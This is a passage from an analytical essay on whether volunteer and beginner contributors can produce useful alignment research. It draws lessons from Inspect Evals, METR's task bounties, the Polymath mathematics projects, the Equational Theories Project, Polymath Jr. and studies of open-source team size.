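Abbas and colleagues don't report how many submissions they rejected or how many hours the volunteers worked, so we can't tell what share of the work was usable or how much volunteer time each evaluation took. The evidence that people use the collection is much better. According to Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, an autumn 2025 funding request, the users include the AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. One institute staff member said CAISI had based its own version of Cybench, a test of hacking ability,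 on the one in the collection. Another called the collection "core to the work I do as a researcher".

Arcadia Impact asked for those statements to support its request, so they were bound to be favorable. But it also reported complaints from six people at the institute and two at CAISI. Some users didn't trust the evaluations and spent time rechecking them. They had found evaluations that crashed and others that went wrong without anyone noticing, for example because a tool was set up badly. Arcadia blamed much of this on the original research code, which wasn't written for serious testing, and on its own lack of staff. It had money for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff and thought it needed three.

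Inspect Evals is good evidence that volunteers can produce something that alignment researchers use, but weaker evidence about beginners. Arcadia Impact mentions one volunteer who joined in July 2024 and had become the project's main senior engineer by January 2025. He may have been new to alignment, but the task was writing software, which he had already done for 20 years.

### METR's hackathon

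In March 2024, METR held a weekend hackathon with Apart Research to collect new tasks for AI agents, with solutions that no model could have seen in training.

Apart Research's *Join the AI Evaluation Tasks Bounty Hackathon* divides the work into ideas, specifications and code. A participant could submit just an idea, such as asking an agent to watch a seller's website and report when computer chips were in stock, and METR would pay $20 if it was good. A full specification, with the instructions and a list of what the agent could use, earned $200 and took 2 to 6 hours. Writing the code took another 6 to 12 hours, plus testing. METR paid for this according to how long the task would take a skilled person, up to $4,500 for a 10-hour task. People who couldn't code could stop at the idea or the specification, and others could take an existing idea from METR's list.

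With payments like these, the participants weren't really volunteers. The hackathon is still a useful test of whether outsiders can do the work, but it doesn't show whether they would do it unpaid.

The main check was to have a person attempt the task. METR's *Quality Assurance* warns that the first version of a task often has serious faults. A missing file might make the task impossible, or a loophole might let the agent cheat. The tester therefore had to be someone other than the task's author, with the right skills but no inside knowledge. They also needed to work with the same files and tools as the agent. Testers timed themselves and answered a list of questions afterwards. METR allowed a shorter check for tasks that would take too long to test in full, and for tasks that someone had already tried elsewhere, such as a homework assignment.

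Checking a ten-hour task is expensive because a tester has to spend ten hours on it, and METR left much of this work to the people who wrote the tasks. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, an outsider who wrote a task in April 2024 says he had to find and manage a tester himself. Both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says they were honest, but he didn't like the incentive. Some errors also got through. METR's data listed the easy version of his task as taking 18 hours and the hard version as taking 10.

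METR used the task in a well-known study of the length of tasks AI agents can complete, so at least some outside contributions were good enough for research. The contributor also repeated the study's analysis without the tasks whose times METR had only estimated. The result was almost the same, so mistakes about individual tasks apparently had little effect on the overall trend. One of METR's researchers replied that good tasks are very expensive to create. METR had paid people more than $150,000 to attempt tasks so that it could time them, on top of what it paid the task authors.

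It is harder to say how many of the hackathon's tasks were usable. Apart Research later took credit for "hundreds of Tasks for METR", but did not separate ideas and specifications from finished tasks. METR reported paying more than $100,000 in bounties, and its rate for finished tasks was $300 for each hour a professional would need. At that rate, $100,000 would pay for about 330 one-hour tasks or 33 ten-hour ones. Unless most of the tasks were short or METR paid several times that amount, "hundreds" probably includes many ideas and specifications.

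### Why both projects closed to newcomers

METR stopped taking submissions in November 2024. Its *Pausing the Bounty* invited people who still wanted to build tasks to get in touch about paid contract work. Similarly, as of UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, Inspect Evals accepts code only from contributors its maintainers have approved in advance. Generality Labs, the nonprofit that now runs the collection, still lets other people report faults, and they can list an evaluation in a separate register if they host the code themselves.

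Neither METR nor Generality Labs gave a reason in its announcement. The most likely reason is that checking a stranger's work took too much effort for what the work was worth. Someone who has already written three good evaluations needs less supervision than someone who has written none, so a project that is short of reviewers gets more from a few regular contributors than from many new ones. Coding agents have probably made this problem worse for Inspect Evals. An agent can now rewrite a published evaluation quickly, especially with a known score to aim for, but a reviewer still has to decide whether to trust the result.

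### Work without a cheap check

A lot of alignment research has no known answer or score to check it against. Someone might argue that a certain way of training a model will teach it to hide its goals, or propose a definition of what it means for an agent to accept correction. The only general way to judge such work is for someone who knows the subject to read it carefully.

Asking several beginners doesn't solve this, because a majority vote is more accurate than one person only if individuals are right more than half the time. If each of five people has a 40% chance of being right about a difficult question, the majority will be right only 32% of the time. Newcomers to alignment have also often read the same introductory material, so they are likely to share misunderstandings.

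In the argument over AI Safety Camp's soft optimisation project, time records could have settled how many hours the team had worked, but there was no comparable way to judge the quality of its post.

Expert reading is also slow. If an experienced researcher needs three hours to judge each write-up, reviewing the 25 projects in one edition of AI Safety Camp would take 75 hours. That's more time than a SPAR mentor working five hours a week gives a team in a whole round.

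Experiments are only partly easy to check. Other people can check whether the code runs and whether the result holds for a different model. It takes more judgement to decide whether a model that lied was trying to deceive anyone or was playing a part that the instructions had suggested. Mathematical work is similar, since a computer can check a proof but not whether the theorem matters for safety.

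A project lead with a conceptual question can still look for tasks within it that are hard to do but easy to check. Finding counterexamples is probably the best such task. If the lead proposes a definition of a safe agent, volunteers can look for an agent that fits the definition but would obviously be dangerous. A team might take weeks to find one, but the lead could often confirm it in an afternoon.

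## Polymath: many people on one hard problem

Sorting galaxies and writing evaluations suit a crowd because organisers can divide the work into pieces. In January 2009, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a crowd could also solve a problem that nobody yet knew how to divide. He proposed picking one hard mathematical problem and working on it in the blog's comments, where anyone could join in. He called the experiment Polymath.

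### The first project

Gowers wanted everyone to show their thinking as it happened, so the rules discouraged participants from going away to do calculations on paper (Barany, 2010, *But this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*). Under the rules, a thought could also be "tentative, incomplete, or even incorrect", and an ideal comment was a "quantum of progress" (Martin and Pease, 2013, *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*).

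The problem concerned the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which people often explain as a version of noughts and crosses in many dimensions. One case of the theorem is about strings of n digits in which every digit is 1, 2 or 3. A "line" is a set of three strings made by replacing every x in a pattern with 1, then with 2, then with 3. For example, the pattern 1x2x gives 1121, 1222 and 1323. The theorem says that any set containing a fixed share of all the strings, say 1%, must contain a complete line if n is large enough. The full theorem covers any number of different digits, not just three.

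Mathematicians already had a proof, but it used difficult methods from another field. Gowers wanted a combinatorial proof of a special case, or else an explanation of why the approach he had in mind wouldn't work. Participants therefore knew that the theorem was true, and even a failed attempt could count as a result if they understood why it failed.

The discussion began on 1 February, and on 10 March Gowers announced that the problem was probably solved. The group had found a proof of the full theorem, using a different approach from the one he had suggested. Writing it up took closer to six months, according to *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a collection of participants' recollections. A three-month volunteer program has to fit in both the research and the write-up.

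Fewer people contributed than Gowers had hoped. Michael Nielsen, a quantum computing researcher whose talk had prompted the experiment, counted more than 1,000 mathematical comments in the first seven weeks. But in *The Polymath project* (2009), he found only 23 people with notable contributions on the project's timeline. Gowers said the number of contributors had "settled down to a handful, all of whom I knew personally". In *On scaling up the Polymath project*, Nielsen attributed this partly to the project's short duration, since open-source software projects had needed years to build their communities.

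### Polymath8 and the gaps between primes

The best-known later project, Polymath8, grew out of a result by Yitang Zhang. Mathematicians have long suspected that there are infinitely many pairs of primes only 2 apart, such as 29 and 31. In May 2013, Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart. Nobody had proved any such limit before. Zhang hadn't tried to make the number small, and other mathematicians soon began lowering it for fun.

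Zhang's argument uses an admissible set, which is a set of k whole numbers that, for every prime p, misses at least one possible remainder on division by p. The set 0, 2, 6 is admissible, but 0, 2, 4 isn't, because dividing its members by 3 gives all three possible remainders. If the argument works for some k, the distance between the smallest and largest numbers in any admissible set of that size is a limit on the gap between primes. Zhang needed k to be 3,500,000. Others could improve the result by finding a narrower set of the same size or by making the argument work for a smaller k.

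This gave Polymath8 a natural division of labour. According to Terence Tao, the UCLA mathematician who led the project, it soon split into five groups:

- Two groups improved different estimates of how evenly the primes are spread.
- One combined those estimates into a single result.
- One turned that result into a value of k.
- One searched for the narrowest admissible set of that size.

Tao compared the arrangement to a factory production line. Whenever one group improved its part, the groups further down the line recalculated theirs, and for several weeks the limit fell almost every day.

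| Limit on the gap | Who proved it |
|---|---|
| 70,000,000 | Yitang Zhang, May 2013 |
| 59,470,640 | Scott Morrison, in a blog post shortly before the project began |
| 4,680 | Polymath8, after about three months of intense work |
| 600 | James Maynard, autumn 2013 |
| 246 | Polymath8 with Maynard, 2014 |

Maynard was a graduate student working on related problems when Zhang's result appeared. He read some of the Polymath posts but didn't take part, and he meant to avoid anything too close to the project. Then he returned to an idea from several months earlier and saw how to get around the obstacle that had stopped him. His method gave a bound of 600 without needing the estimates of how evenly primes are spread, which had been the hardest part of both Zhang's work and Polymath's. Tao had independently begun to reach similar conclusions, though without the exact figures.

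The group was extremely good at improving an existing argument, but the new idea that overtook its result came from people working on their own. After Maynard joined, the group improved his result too. Participants with more experience of large computations made his code faster and ran it on bigger machines, which lowered the limit from 600 to 300, and later refinements lowered it to 246.

It is harder to say what would have happened without the project. Philippe Michel, who joined with three colleagues, thinks the four of them would never have published their technical improvement on their own and would probably have forgotten it. Other small improvements might have come out slowly as separate papers, or not at all once Maynard's result was known. Maynard's method made the limit of 4,680 out of date before the group had published it, but the group's estimates were still useful for a related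 question about larger clusters of primes.

The work also took a lot of time. Tao estimated that the first phase took several months of his time, and he shelved a long research project during it. Andrew Sutherland, who worked on admissible sets, spent most of a summer on the work. In Polymath, Maynard and Pace Nielsen, then an assistant professor, warn that hiring and tenure committees might give junior people little credit for this kind of collaboration.

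### The projects that stalled

The Polymath wiki lists 16 numbered projects that mathematicians proposed or launched between 2009 and 2018, of which Polymath1 and Polymath8 are the famous ones. Only six of the 16 led to a peer-reviewed paper under the collective name. One of those six, Polymath14, solved its problem in five days. Participants in Polymath4 didn't find the faster way they sought to find large primes with certainty, but they published a modest partial result.

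Several other Polymath projects started with about as much activity as the successful ones, then ran into obstacles and lost people until too few were left to continue. In *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice*, Pease, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue that these projects failed because nobody found the necessary mathematical breakthrough, not because the format was bad. That may well be true, but it is hard to test because people tend to leave when progress stalls, and their leaving makes a breakthrough less likely.

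A project that stalls can also turn out to have been worthwhile. Polymath5, launched in January 2010, took on a question from the mathematician Paul Erdős about endless lists of +1s and −1s. For any such list, you can choose a step d and keep a running total of every d-th term. Erdős asked whether, for every list and every limit, some step gives a total that passes that limit, above or below zero. For example, if the signs alternate starting with +1, the running total of every term is only ever 1 or 0, but the running total of every second term goes −1, −2, −3 and so on without end.

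The Polymath5 group didn't find the answer, and activity had ceased by the end of 2012. But it had shown, roughly, that it would be enough to study lists with a special structure, in which term 6 equals term 2 times term 3, and likewise for any other product. In a list like that, the sum of every d-th term is just the ordinary sum multiplied by term d. Since term d is either +1 or −1, the size of the sum doesn't depend on the step, and the problem becomes much simpler. (The actual argument uses randomly chosen lists and allows other values besides +1 and −1.)

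In September 2015, Uwe Stroinski, who taught mathematics in Germany and had a doctorate in the subject, commented on Tao's blog that another problem Tao was working on might be related to Erdős's question. Tao at first thought the connection was superficial, Scientific American reported, but he submitted a full solution less than two weeks later. Tao (2015) proved in *The Erdos discrepancy problem* that every list breaks every limit. Two of the proof's three main ingredients came from Polymath5, and the third was a result in number theory that Tao had recently proved himself.

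Polymath5 looked like a failure at the end of 2012, but Tao later used its partial results. He could do so because the group's members had posted them publicly, in enough detail for someone else to build on. Some unfinished alignment projects could also prove useful later, though one such case is no reason to expect many.

### What comment counts can show

Polymath left an unusually complete record because nearly all the discussion took place in public comments with names and times attached. A 2022 statistical study of this record covers Polymath1, 4, 5, 8 and 15. Each of these projects had 57 to 199 contributors and 545 to 3,363 posts.

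In four of the five projects, the most active tenth of contributors wrote about 80% of the posts. In Polymath4, the most active fifth did. The 80% share is very close to the 79% that Sauermann and Franzoni found on Zooniverse, even though sorting galaxies is very different from proving theorems. The most active contributors also replied mostly to each other, as did occasional contributors, and both did so more often than chance would explain.

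The study then compares the number of people posting each day with the number of posts, both averaged over a week. The number of posts grew roughly as the number of people raised to the power 1.46. The exponent would be 1 if everyone always wrote the same amount. At 1.46, doubling the number of people multiplies the posts by about 2.75, so the average person writes about 38% more. The exponent ranged from 1.22 to 1.65 in the individual projects. The most active members also wrote more on days when more occasional contributors were around, which the study interprets as a sign that newcomers stimulate the regulars.

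A simpler explanation is that exciting progress, such as a sharp fall in the limit on prime gaps, probably drew more people to the blog and gave the regulars more to talk about. Both numbers would then rise together even if the visitors had no effect on anyone. Researchers who study open-source software disagree about whether larger groups get more done per person, and this result doesn't settle the question.

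A bigger problem is that the number of posts doesn't measure progress. Gergely Harcos, who took part in Polymath8, recalls posting several different "proofs" of an inequality that turned out to be false. Each counts as a post, just like the comment that finally lowered the limit. Posts that explain an idea to a newcomer count too, so a project could look more productive because it spent more of its time on coordination.

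The 2022 study tries to measure new ideas using a dictionary of about 25,000 mathematical terms. A post scores high if its terms differ from those in earlier posts but often appear in later ones. In Polymath1, 4 and 8, the most active group wrote more high-scoring posts than its share of all posts would predict. In Polymath15, the next most active group did best, and in Polymath5 it was the occasional contributors. So people who rarely posted could sometimes turn the discussion in a new direction. But the score doesn't measure whether that direction was good. A mistaken idea that people argued about for a week would score well, while a comment that completed a proof and ended the discussion could score badly.

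People who understand the mathematics could do better by labelling each post by hand. *CrowdMath* (2026) does this for a program that MIT PRIMES and the company Art of Problem Solving have run since 2016, in which students work together online on unsolved problems. The labels show whether a post completed a proof, advanced one, asked a useful question or claimed a proof with a serious error. An alignment program could label its teams' notes similarly, although deciding what counts as a serious error would take longer.

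Even good judges may not recognise an important idea when it first appears. *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* (Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, 2016) studied all the Polymath projects then available and tested whether software could pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights. The software did clearly better than chance and about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics, but the task was difficult for both. Someone supervising a team of beginners might easily miss an important comment.

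The 2022 study is also biased because it covers only projects that led to a published paper. The abandoned projects left too little data for its methods. But several of them began with similar levels of participation, so they might have shown the same 80% share and the same rise in posts per person. If they did, neither pattern would help explain why a project succeeds.

### Leaders and newcomers

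In *The Polymath Project*, Cranshaw and Kittur (2011) studied who did what in Polymath1. A small share of users wrote most of the content, but almost all users contributed something influential. Cranshaw and Kittur judged influence partly by how other comments referred to a contribution. Some people wrote very few comments, but those comments turned out to be very important. A participant's seniority, estimated from citations of their published work, didn't predict how much they wrote or how important their comments were.

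We can't conclude from this sample that beginners did as well as experts, because everyone in it had read a technical discussion and decided that they had something to add. Counts of comments leave out people who followed along silently. Andrew Gibson, an undergraduate at the University of Memphis, followed Polymath8 with his classmates and a professor. He found it immensely educational, but most of the proof was over their heads, and he suspects that many other students also kept quiet because they had nothing to contribute.

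Joining late was difficult even for people with the right background. Most of Polymath1's core members started very early. Later newcomers had to catch up on hundreds of technical comments before they could say anything useful. Cranshaw and Kittur recommended helping newcomers work out what to read, what background to learn and which tasks to take on. Volunteer alignment programs already do some of this by admitting everyone at the same time and giving them a mentor or project lead.

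The leaders mostly kept the discussion usable. They summarised progress, said which ideas seemed relevant, suggested where to go next and did a lot of the mathematics themselves. Gowers, Tao and one other participant stood out. At one point, Tao led work on exact answers for small cases while Gowers led the attempts at a general proof, and this division worked well. Attempts to split the work further within those two efforts mostly failed, except for a reading group on background material.

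Pease and colleagues say that Cranshaw and Kittur should have done more to justify their measure of leadership, but the participants' own accounts also suggest that leadership mattered. Emmanuel Kowalski checked the first Polymath8 paper, which was more than 150 pages long, line by line and found only one minor mathematical mistake. Referees later found a few more. Kowalski thought a paper that long could have had serious errors without "a strong guiding hand like Tao's", because its authors had worked on separate parts and few had mastered the whole argument.

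### Letting a computer check the proofs

Polymath relied on people to read and combine the contributions. The Equational Theories Project, which Tao launched in September 2024, was far too large for that. It concerned simple algebraic laws about an operation, written ∘, that combines any two members of a set into a member of that set. For example, the operation is commutative if x∘y always equals y∘x, and associative if (x∘y)∘z always equals x∘(y∘z).

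The game of rock, paper, scissors shows that the commutative law doesn't imply the associative law. Let x∘y be the winner when x plays y, and let x∘x be x. This operation is commutative because the winner doesn't depend on which player you name first. But it isn't associative, because (rock∘paper)∘scissors = paper∘scissors = scissors, while rock∘(paper∘scissors) = rock∘scissors = rock.

There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times. The project set out to answer the same question for every ordered pair of them, a total of 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than fifty contributors finished answering them in April 2025.

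Most of the questions were easy. A computer tried every possible operation on sets of up to four elements, and 524 of these were enough to answer about 62% of the questions. Contributors then developed other methods and ran existing theorem-proving software. Perhaps two dozen questions each needed their own delicate construction, and the hardest took months to settle. Because the questions varied so much in difficulty, a newcomer could do something useful on the first day, and an idea that failed on hard questions could still work on easier ones.

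Contributors had to submit their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A small, heavily tested part of the software does the checking, so a maintainer can accept a stranger's proof without following the argument. Bolan and colleagues say that many of the informal proofs contained significant errors, which the maintainers would have had to find themselves without Lean.

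The organisers also automated much of the administration. They posted tasks on GitHub, and contributors claimed them by leaving a comment. Software made sure no two people claimed the same task. In an earlier project, Tao had kept track of claims by hand. When a contributor submitted a proof, automatic tests ran and a person reviewed it before adding it to the project.

Lean doesn't check whether a theorem means what its author intended, so a correct proof about a wrong definition still passes. The maintainers therefore had to review definitions and theorem statements, as well as looking after the software and helping people who were stuck. Bolan and colleagues compare the maintainers' role to that of the senior scientists on a large experiment, and say the project started with too few maintainers. Early on, contributors built a theory of one kind of algebraic object before realising that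 Lean's standard library already had one.

This limits what alignment programs can borrow. Lean would be very useful to a project lead who had fixed the definitions and listed the statements to prove or disprove. But in much theoretical alignment work, people disagree about the definitions, and a correct proof about a bad definition of "safe" isn't useful.

### Polymath Jr.

Polymath and the Equational Theories Project were open to anyone who could keep up. Polymath Jr., an online summer program for undergraduates, is closer to SPAR because students apply and then work in groups under a mentor. It had completed six summers when its organisers, Franklin, Miller and Rose, gave a talk in January 2026 (*The Polymath Jr Program*). It is meant particularly for students who don't have other opportunities to do research.

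A professor who is an expert in the field runs each project, with doctoral students and postdocs as additional mentors. Every group aims to prove and publish a new result, according to Williams College (2025), which hosts the program. Some students present their work to other mathematicians, and the Joint Mathematics Meetings gave a whole morning session to this work (*AMS Special Session on Polymath Jr REU Student Research Session*, 2025).

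This is probably the best existing model for a volunteer alignment program whose goal is direct research output. The professor can choose a question small enough for a summer, knows which methods are likely to work on it, and can tell whether the students' proof is right. The model also requires more experienced supervision than an AI Safety Camp team usually gets. In their talk, Franklin and colleagues asked for more professors and postdocs to run groups and for graduate students to help. Some graduate mentors are paid and others volunteer.

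The papers alone don't show whether the research justifies this much supervision. The professor, like a SPAR mentor, might have answered the question faster alone. Comparing Polymath Jr. with SPAR would require knowing what share of groups publish, how many hours the mentors spend, and whether other mathematicians use the results. Without those figures, the program is better evidence that supervised beginners can attempt original research than that their research is worth the effort.

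### What AI has changed

In 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, often with proofs checked in Lean. This weakens the original case for a project like Polymath, that somebody in a large enough group would know the right technique or remember the right paper. In Polymath8, for example, participants quickly noticed that someone else had already worked out an optimisation the group had just done. AI models can now do much of this searching. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe how the model helped them find published solutions to ten of Erdős's problems that an online index hadn't marked as solved.

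The Equational Theories Project would also need far fewer people today. Its contributors found language models useful for writing code but little help with the hardest questions, and models have improved a great deal since then. Because the project had a precise list of statements and an automatic way to check results, agents could now do most of the work, though people would still have to choose the questions.

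Gowers is now on the team behind Renaissance Philanthropy's *Polymath Plus*, a planned successor in which AI will manage the discussion, suggest ideas and verify proofs. If it works, participants may spend less time catching up on old comments, which was one of the main things that kept newcomers out of the original.

### What alignment teams usually lack

Sutherland listed four things that made Polymath8 a good candidate for a large collaboration. The problem was famous enough to attract people, it split into fairly independent parts, it had a clear goal with a number to measure progress, and it had a very capable leader. Alignment attracts plenty of applicants, and a good project lead can often find a way to divide the work, but it is harder to find a very capable leader or a clear goal with measurable progress.

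Everyone in Polymath8 knew they were trying to make one number smaller. Jeremy Gillen's soft optimisation team at AI Safety Camp had no such number to measure its progress from month to month. The team also moved away from its original question, which may have been the right decision, since people often have to work out what the question is before they can answer it.

Polymath also had experts who were there nearly every day. For months, Tao read the comments, corrected mistakes, wrote long explanations of the difficult parts and kept everyone informed of the latest results. A SPAR mentor can't do that in a few hours a week. An AI Safety Camp lead usually has more time but may be learning the subject along with everyone else.

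Finally, mathematicians largely agree about what counts as success. When Maynard lowered the limit to 600, the Polymath8 participants changed their plans without needing to discuss whether his result was better than theirs. An alignment team that reads about a rival approach may spend weeks arguing about whether it is an improvement.

Most of the Polymath projects that stalled also had precise problems and the same standards of proof, so a project lead who copies the format can't count on a result. But any team can record its partial results and dead ends in public as it works, as Polymath did. Tao could still use Polymath5's notes almost three years after the group had stopped working.

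## Open-source software: the costs of coordination and review

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. If the same is true of research, a program can't make up for its participants' inexperience by putting more of them on a team.

Open-source software, whose code anyone can read, change and reuse, looks like an exception. Some projects have thousands of contributors, many of them unpaid, and companies worldwide depend on the results.

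### Brooks's law

*From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2015) explains Brooks's two main reasons. Newcomers need time to learn before they are productive, and while they learn, they take up the time of the people who teach them. The number of pairs of people who may need to talk to each other also grows much faster than the group.

A group of n people has n(n−1)/2 possible communication links, one for each pair. A team of four has 6. The 23 people who made notable contributions to the first Polymath project had 253, about 42 times as many, though the group was less than six times as large.

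How late a new person joins matters a lot. Suppose a volunteer team of four adds a fifth member who works ten hours a week. The newcomer spends 30 hours learning, and the others spend a total of 15 hours teaching. Coordinating with each of the four others takes half an hour a week from both people, or four hours a week in total. The team therefore gains six hours a week but loses 45 hours at the start, so it breaks even after seven and a half weeks. The new member adds a net 27 hours of work if twelve weeks remain, but leaves the team nine hours worse off if only six remain.

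By the same reasoning, a four-person team that loses a member after week six of a 13-week program gains only about four hours by finding a replacement, so it would do better to drop part of the project.

### How open-source projects avoid most of the links

The formula counts possible links, and a well-organised project uses few of them. Programmers divide large programs into modules that exchange data in an agreed form, so someone who works on how a program reads files doesn't need to know how another module draws the screen. If 23 people form five groups of four and one group of three, they have 33 links within the groups. If one person from each group also talks to their counterparts in the other groups, that adds 15 links, for a total of 48, compared with 253 if everyone talks to everyone.

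Maintainers, who look after a project and decide what goes into it, reduce the number further. On GitHub, a contributor can copy the code, change it and send the maintainers a *pull request*, a request to merge the change into the project. The contributor may never speak to the other contributors, so much of the remaining coordination falls to the maintainers, who have to understand how all the changes fit together.

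Volunteer alignment programs have a similar structure. The 130 participants in AI Safety Camp's 2024 edition had 8,385 possible links between them, but splitting 130 people into 26 teams of five leaves only 260 links within teams. A program can therefore add teams without making coordination harder for the existing ones, as long as it can find people to lead them. Dividing the work within a team is harder, because one member can't do much to interpret the measurements while another is still deciding what to measure.

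There is some evidence that working on other people's code slows developers down. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) studied 201 projects and found lower output per developer where a larger share of edits were to code someone else had written. However, output was higher where developers had worked on the code of more colleagues. That may be partly because people who write more code also come across more of other people's, so it doesn't show that contact with colleagues raised output.

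### Do larger groups get more done?

Researchers have tested Brooks's law on GitHub's public records and reached opposite conclusions. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, found that output grew faster than the number of people. They divided each project's history into five-day windows and counted the *commits* (saved changes to the code) and the people who made them in each window. The number of commits grew roughly as the number of people to the power 4/3, so doubling the group multiplied output by about 2.5. The exponent of 1.46 for posts in Polymath comes from the same kind of calculation.

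Scholtes and colleagues found that output per developer fell as teams grew. They measured output by counting the characters that each change added, removed or replaced. They didn't count commits because developers on large teams tend to split their work into smaller commits to avoid conflicting changes.

| | Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 164 chosen at random, with 5 to 1,678 contributors | 58 of the most copied on GitHub, with at least 50 developers each |
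| Output | Commits in five days | Characters changed in seven days |
| Group size | People who committed in the same five days | People who committed in the past 295 days |
| Total output when the group doubles | 2.5 times as much | 1.1 times as much |

Scholtes and colleagues' last figure probably exaggerates how much coordination reduces output. Someone who corrected a spelling mistake nine months ago still counts as a member of the team, so a project with many occasional contributors looks unproductive even if they take up nobody's time. When Scholtes and colleagues divided each week's output among only the people active that week, doubling the team reduced output per person by about 22%, compared with 45% when they divided it among the whole team.

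The result from Sornette and colleagues also has two possible explanations, with different lessons for a volunteer program. Contributors might stimulate each other, for example when one person's change gives another an idea. Or a larger group might be more likely to include somebody extraordinarily productive.

Under the second explanation, the same exponent can arise without contributors helping each other. Suppose the share of people who make more than r commits is about 1/r^μ, where a lower μ means more unequal contributions. In a group of c people, the top contributor is roughly in the top 1/c of this distribution, so 1/r^μ = 1/c, and that person makes about c^(1/μ) commits. If μ is below 1, the top contributor accounts for a sizeable part of the total, so the total also grows as c^(1/μ). With μ = 3/4, it grows as c^(4/3).

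If contributors stimulate each other, a program should consider larger teams. If the gain comes from finding a few exceptional people, it should admit more people but can keep teams small. Sornette and colleagues didn't try to determine which explanation was right.

Maillart and Sornette (2016) argued in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, a reply to Scholtes and colleagues, that the two studies had looked at different kinds of project. The faster-than-proportional growth faded once more than 30 to 50 people were active at a time, and Scholtes and colleagues had deliberately chosen large projects. This difference explains only part of the disagreement.

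Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tried each method on the other study's projects and found that the answer depended mostly on the method. With Sornette's method, 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects showed faster-than-proportional growth, while with Scholtes's method, 130 of the 159 Sornette projects they could locate showed slower-than-proportional growth.

Both methods had a bias. Sornette and colleagues left out periods without a statistically clear relationship between the number of people and output, which removed many of the weak results. Scholtes and colleagues included each project's first days on GitHub, when one or two people often upload a lot of code they wrote earlier, which makes very small teams look extremely productive. The share of projects with faster-than-proportional growth originally differed by 99 percentage points between the studies. After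 Gut and Goldman corrected both methods and used all the projects, the difference was still 49 points.

Gote and colleagues probably provide the best guide, because they deliberately sampled teams of every size from two people to more than 1,700. After allowing for how people worked on each other's code, they found that doubling a team's size was associated with 22% to 30% less output per person, so the larger team would still produce 40% to 56% more in total. Their study wasn't an independent check on the one by Scholtes and colleagues, because all three of those researchers worked on both. Team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation, and output per person in small teams differed by a factor of up to about 10,000, so who is on a team and what they are doing matter much more than its size.

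All of these studies measure the amount of code and provide little evidence of its worth. Still, they suggest that a program with eight volunteers should usually form two teams of four, unless the project needs all eight people. The evidence is less clear for very small teams. Two of the eight measures in Gote's study initially suggested that the best size was 7 or 19 people, but this pattern disappeared when the analysis accounted for who edited whose code.

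### People who contribute once

Open-source projects can accept help from people who never come back, whom Pinto, Steinmacher and Gerosa call casual contributors in *More Common Than You Think*. Casual contributors were 49% of all contributors in the projects studied but made only 1.7% of the contributions, according to *The story behind casual contributors*, a summary of the research. On average, each of the other contributors made about 55 times as many contributions as a casual contributor.

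The changes were often more than cosmetic. In a sample the researchers read by hand, 30% fixed bugs, 29% corrected grammar or spelling, 19% proposed new features and 9% reorganised existing code. A bug fix from a stranger can be very useful, and a maintainer can often check it by running the program.

Paid developers who contribute only once tend to do more substantial work than volunteers who do the same. *How Are Paid and Volunteer Open Source Developers Different?* (2024) examines the project behind the programming language Rust. About 70% of the one-time commits by paid developers added features or fixed bugs, compared with 45% of those by volunteers. Another 41% of the volunteers' one-time commits polished what was already there. The paid developers probably came because their employers needed a particular change, whereas the volunteers may have been looking for something small enough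 to try.

Outsiders contribute less to scientific software, which is closer to alignment research because contributors need to understand the science as well as the code. *Characterizing the Roles of Contributors in Open-source Scientific Software Projects* (Milewicz, Pinto and Rodeghero, 2020) studied seven such projects. Senior researchers usually made at least half of the commits, and averaged 72%. Graduate students and other junior researchers also contributed a lot, and made nearly all the commits in one project. Outside contributors were rare and typically active for only a day.

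An alignment project might get a useful bug fix from someone who spends a day on it, but it is unlikely to get much of its research that way. Most of the work will have to come from people who stay long enough to learn the subject.

### Google Summer of Code

The closest open-source equivalent to a program like SPAR is Google Summer of Code, which has matched newcomers with mentors at open-source projects since 2005. Organisations suggest projects, applicants write proposals, and the organisations choose among them. Participants spend a few weeks getting to know the code and their mentor, then usually work for 12 weeks, which they and their mentor can agree to extend to 22. Unlike most volunteer programs, it pays participants a stipend, funded by Google. The amount depends on where they live and how long the project lasts, and they generally have to reach set milestones to receive it.

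Popoola (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Pull Requests for Google Summer of Code*, found that projects had merged 85.7% of 17,232 pull requests by participants from 2020 to 2023. The true rate is probably lower, because the pull requests came from links on participants' own pages about their work. People who gave up are less likely to have written such a page, and those who did write one may have left out their failures.

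The high rate also reflects a lot of help from reviewers. The average pull request received 9.5 comments on the code and 4.3 in the general discussion. Reviewers asked for changes to the program's logic, tests and error handling. A maintainer who merged a pull request thought the final version was worth having, but may have spent as much time on it as writing the code would have taken.

Many of the projects hope that participants will stay, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Google Summer of Code* (2019) cites a study of scientific software projects in which 18% of students later became mentors, but that was only four of 22. It also cites research in which students who had already written a fair amount of code were more likely to stay. Some of them might have become regular contributors without the program.

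A much larger study, *Same Project, Different Start* (Ouf and Guizani, 2026), compared 2,001 people who joined open-source projects through organised events with 2,001 who joined the same projects on their own. Of the event participants, 909 came through mentored programs, mostly Google Summer of Code. The others came through events such as Hacktoberfest, which encourages people to submit small changes during October and doesn't assign mentors.

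About 14% of the mentored newcomers became core contributors, defined as the smallest group responsible for 80% of a project's commits. The figure was 10.6% for the other events and 9.6% for people who joined on their own. Even if the program caused the whole difference between 14% and 9.6%, it produced only about one additional core contributor for every 23 people mentored.

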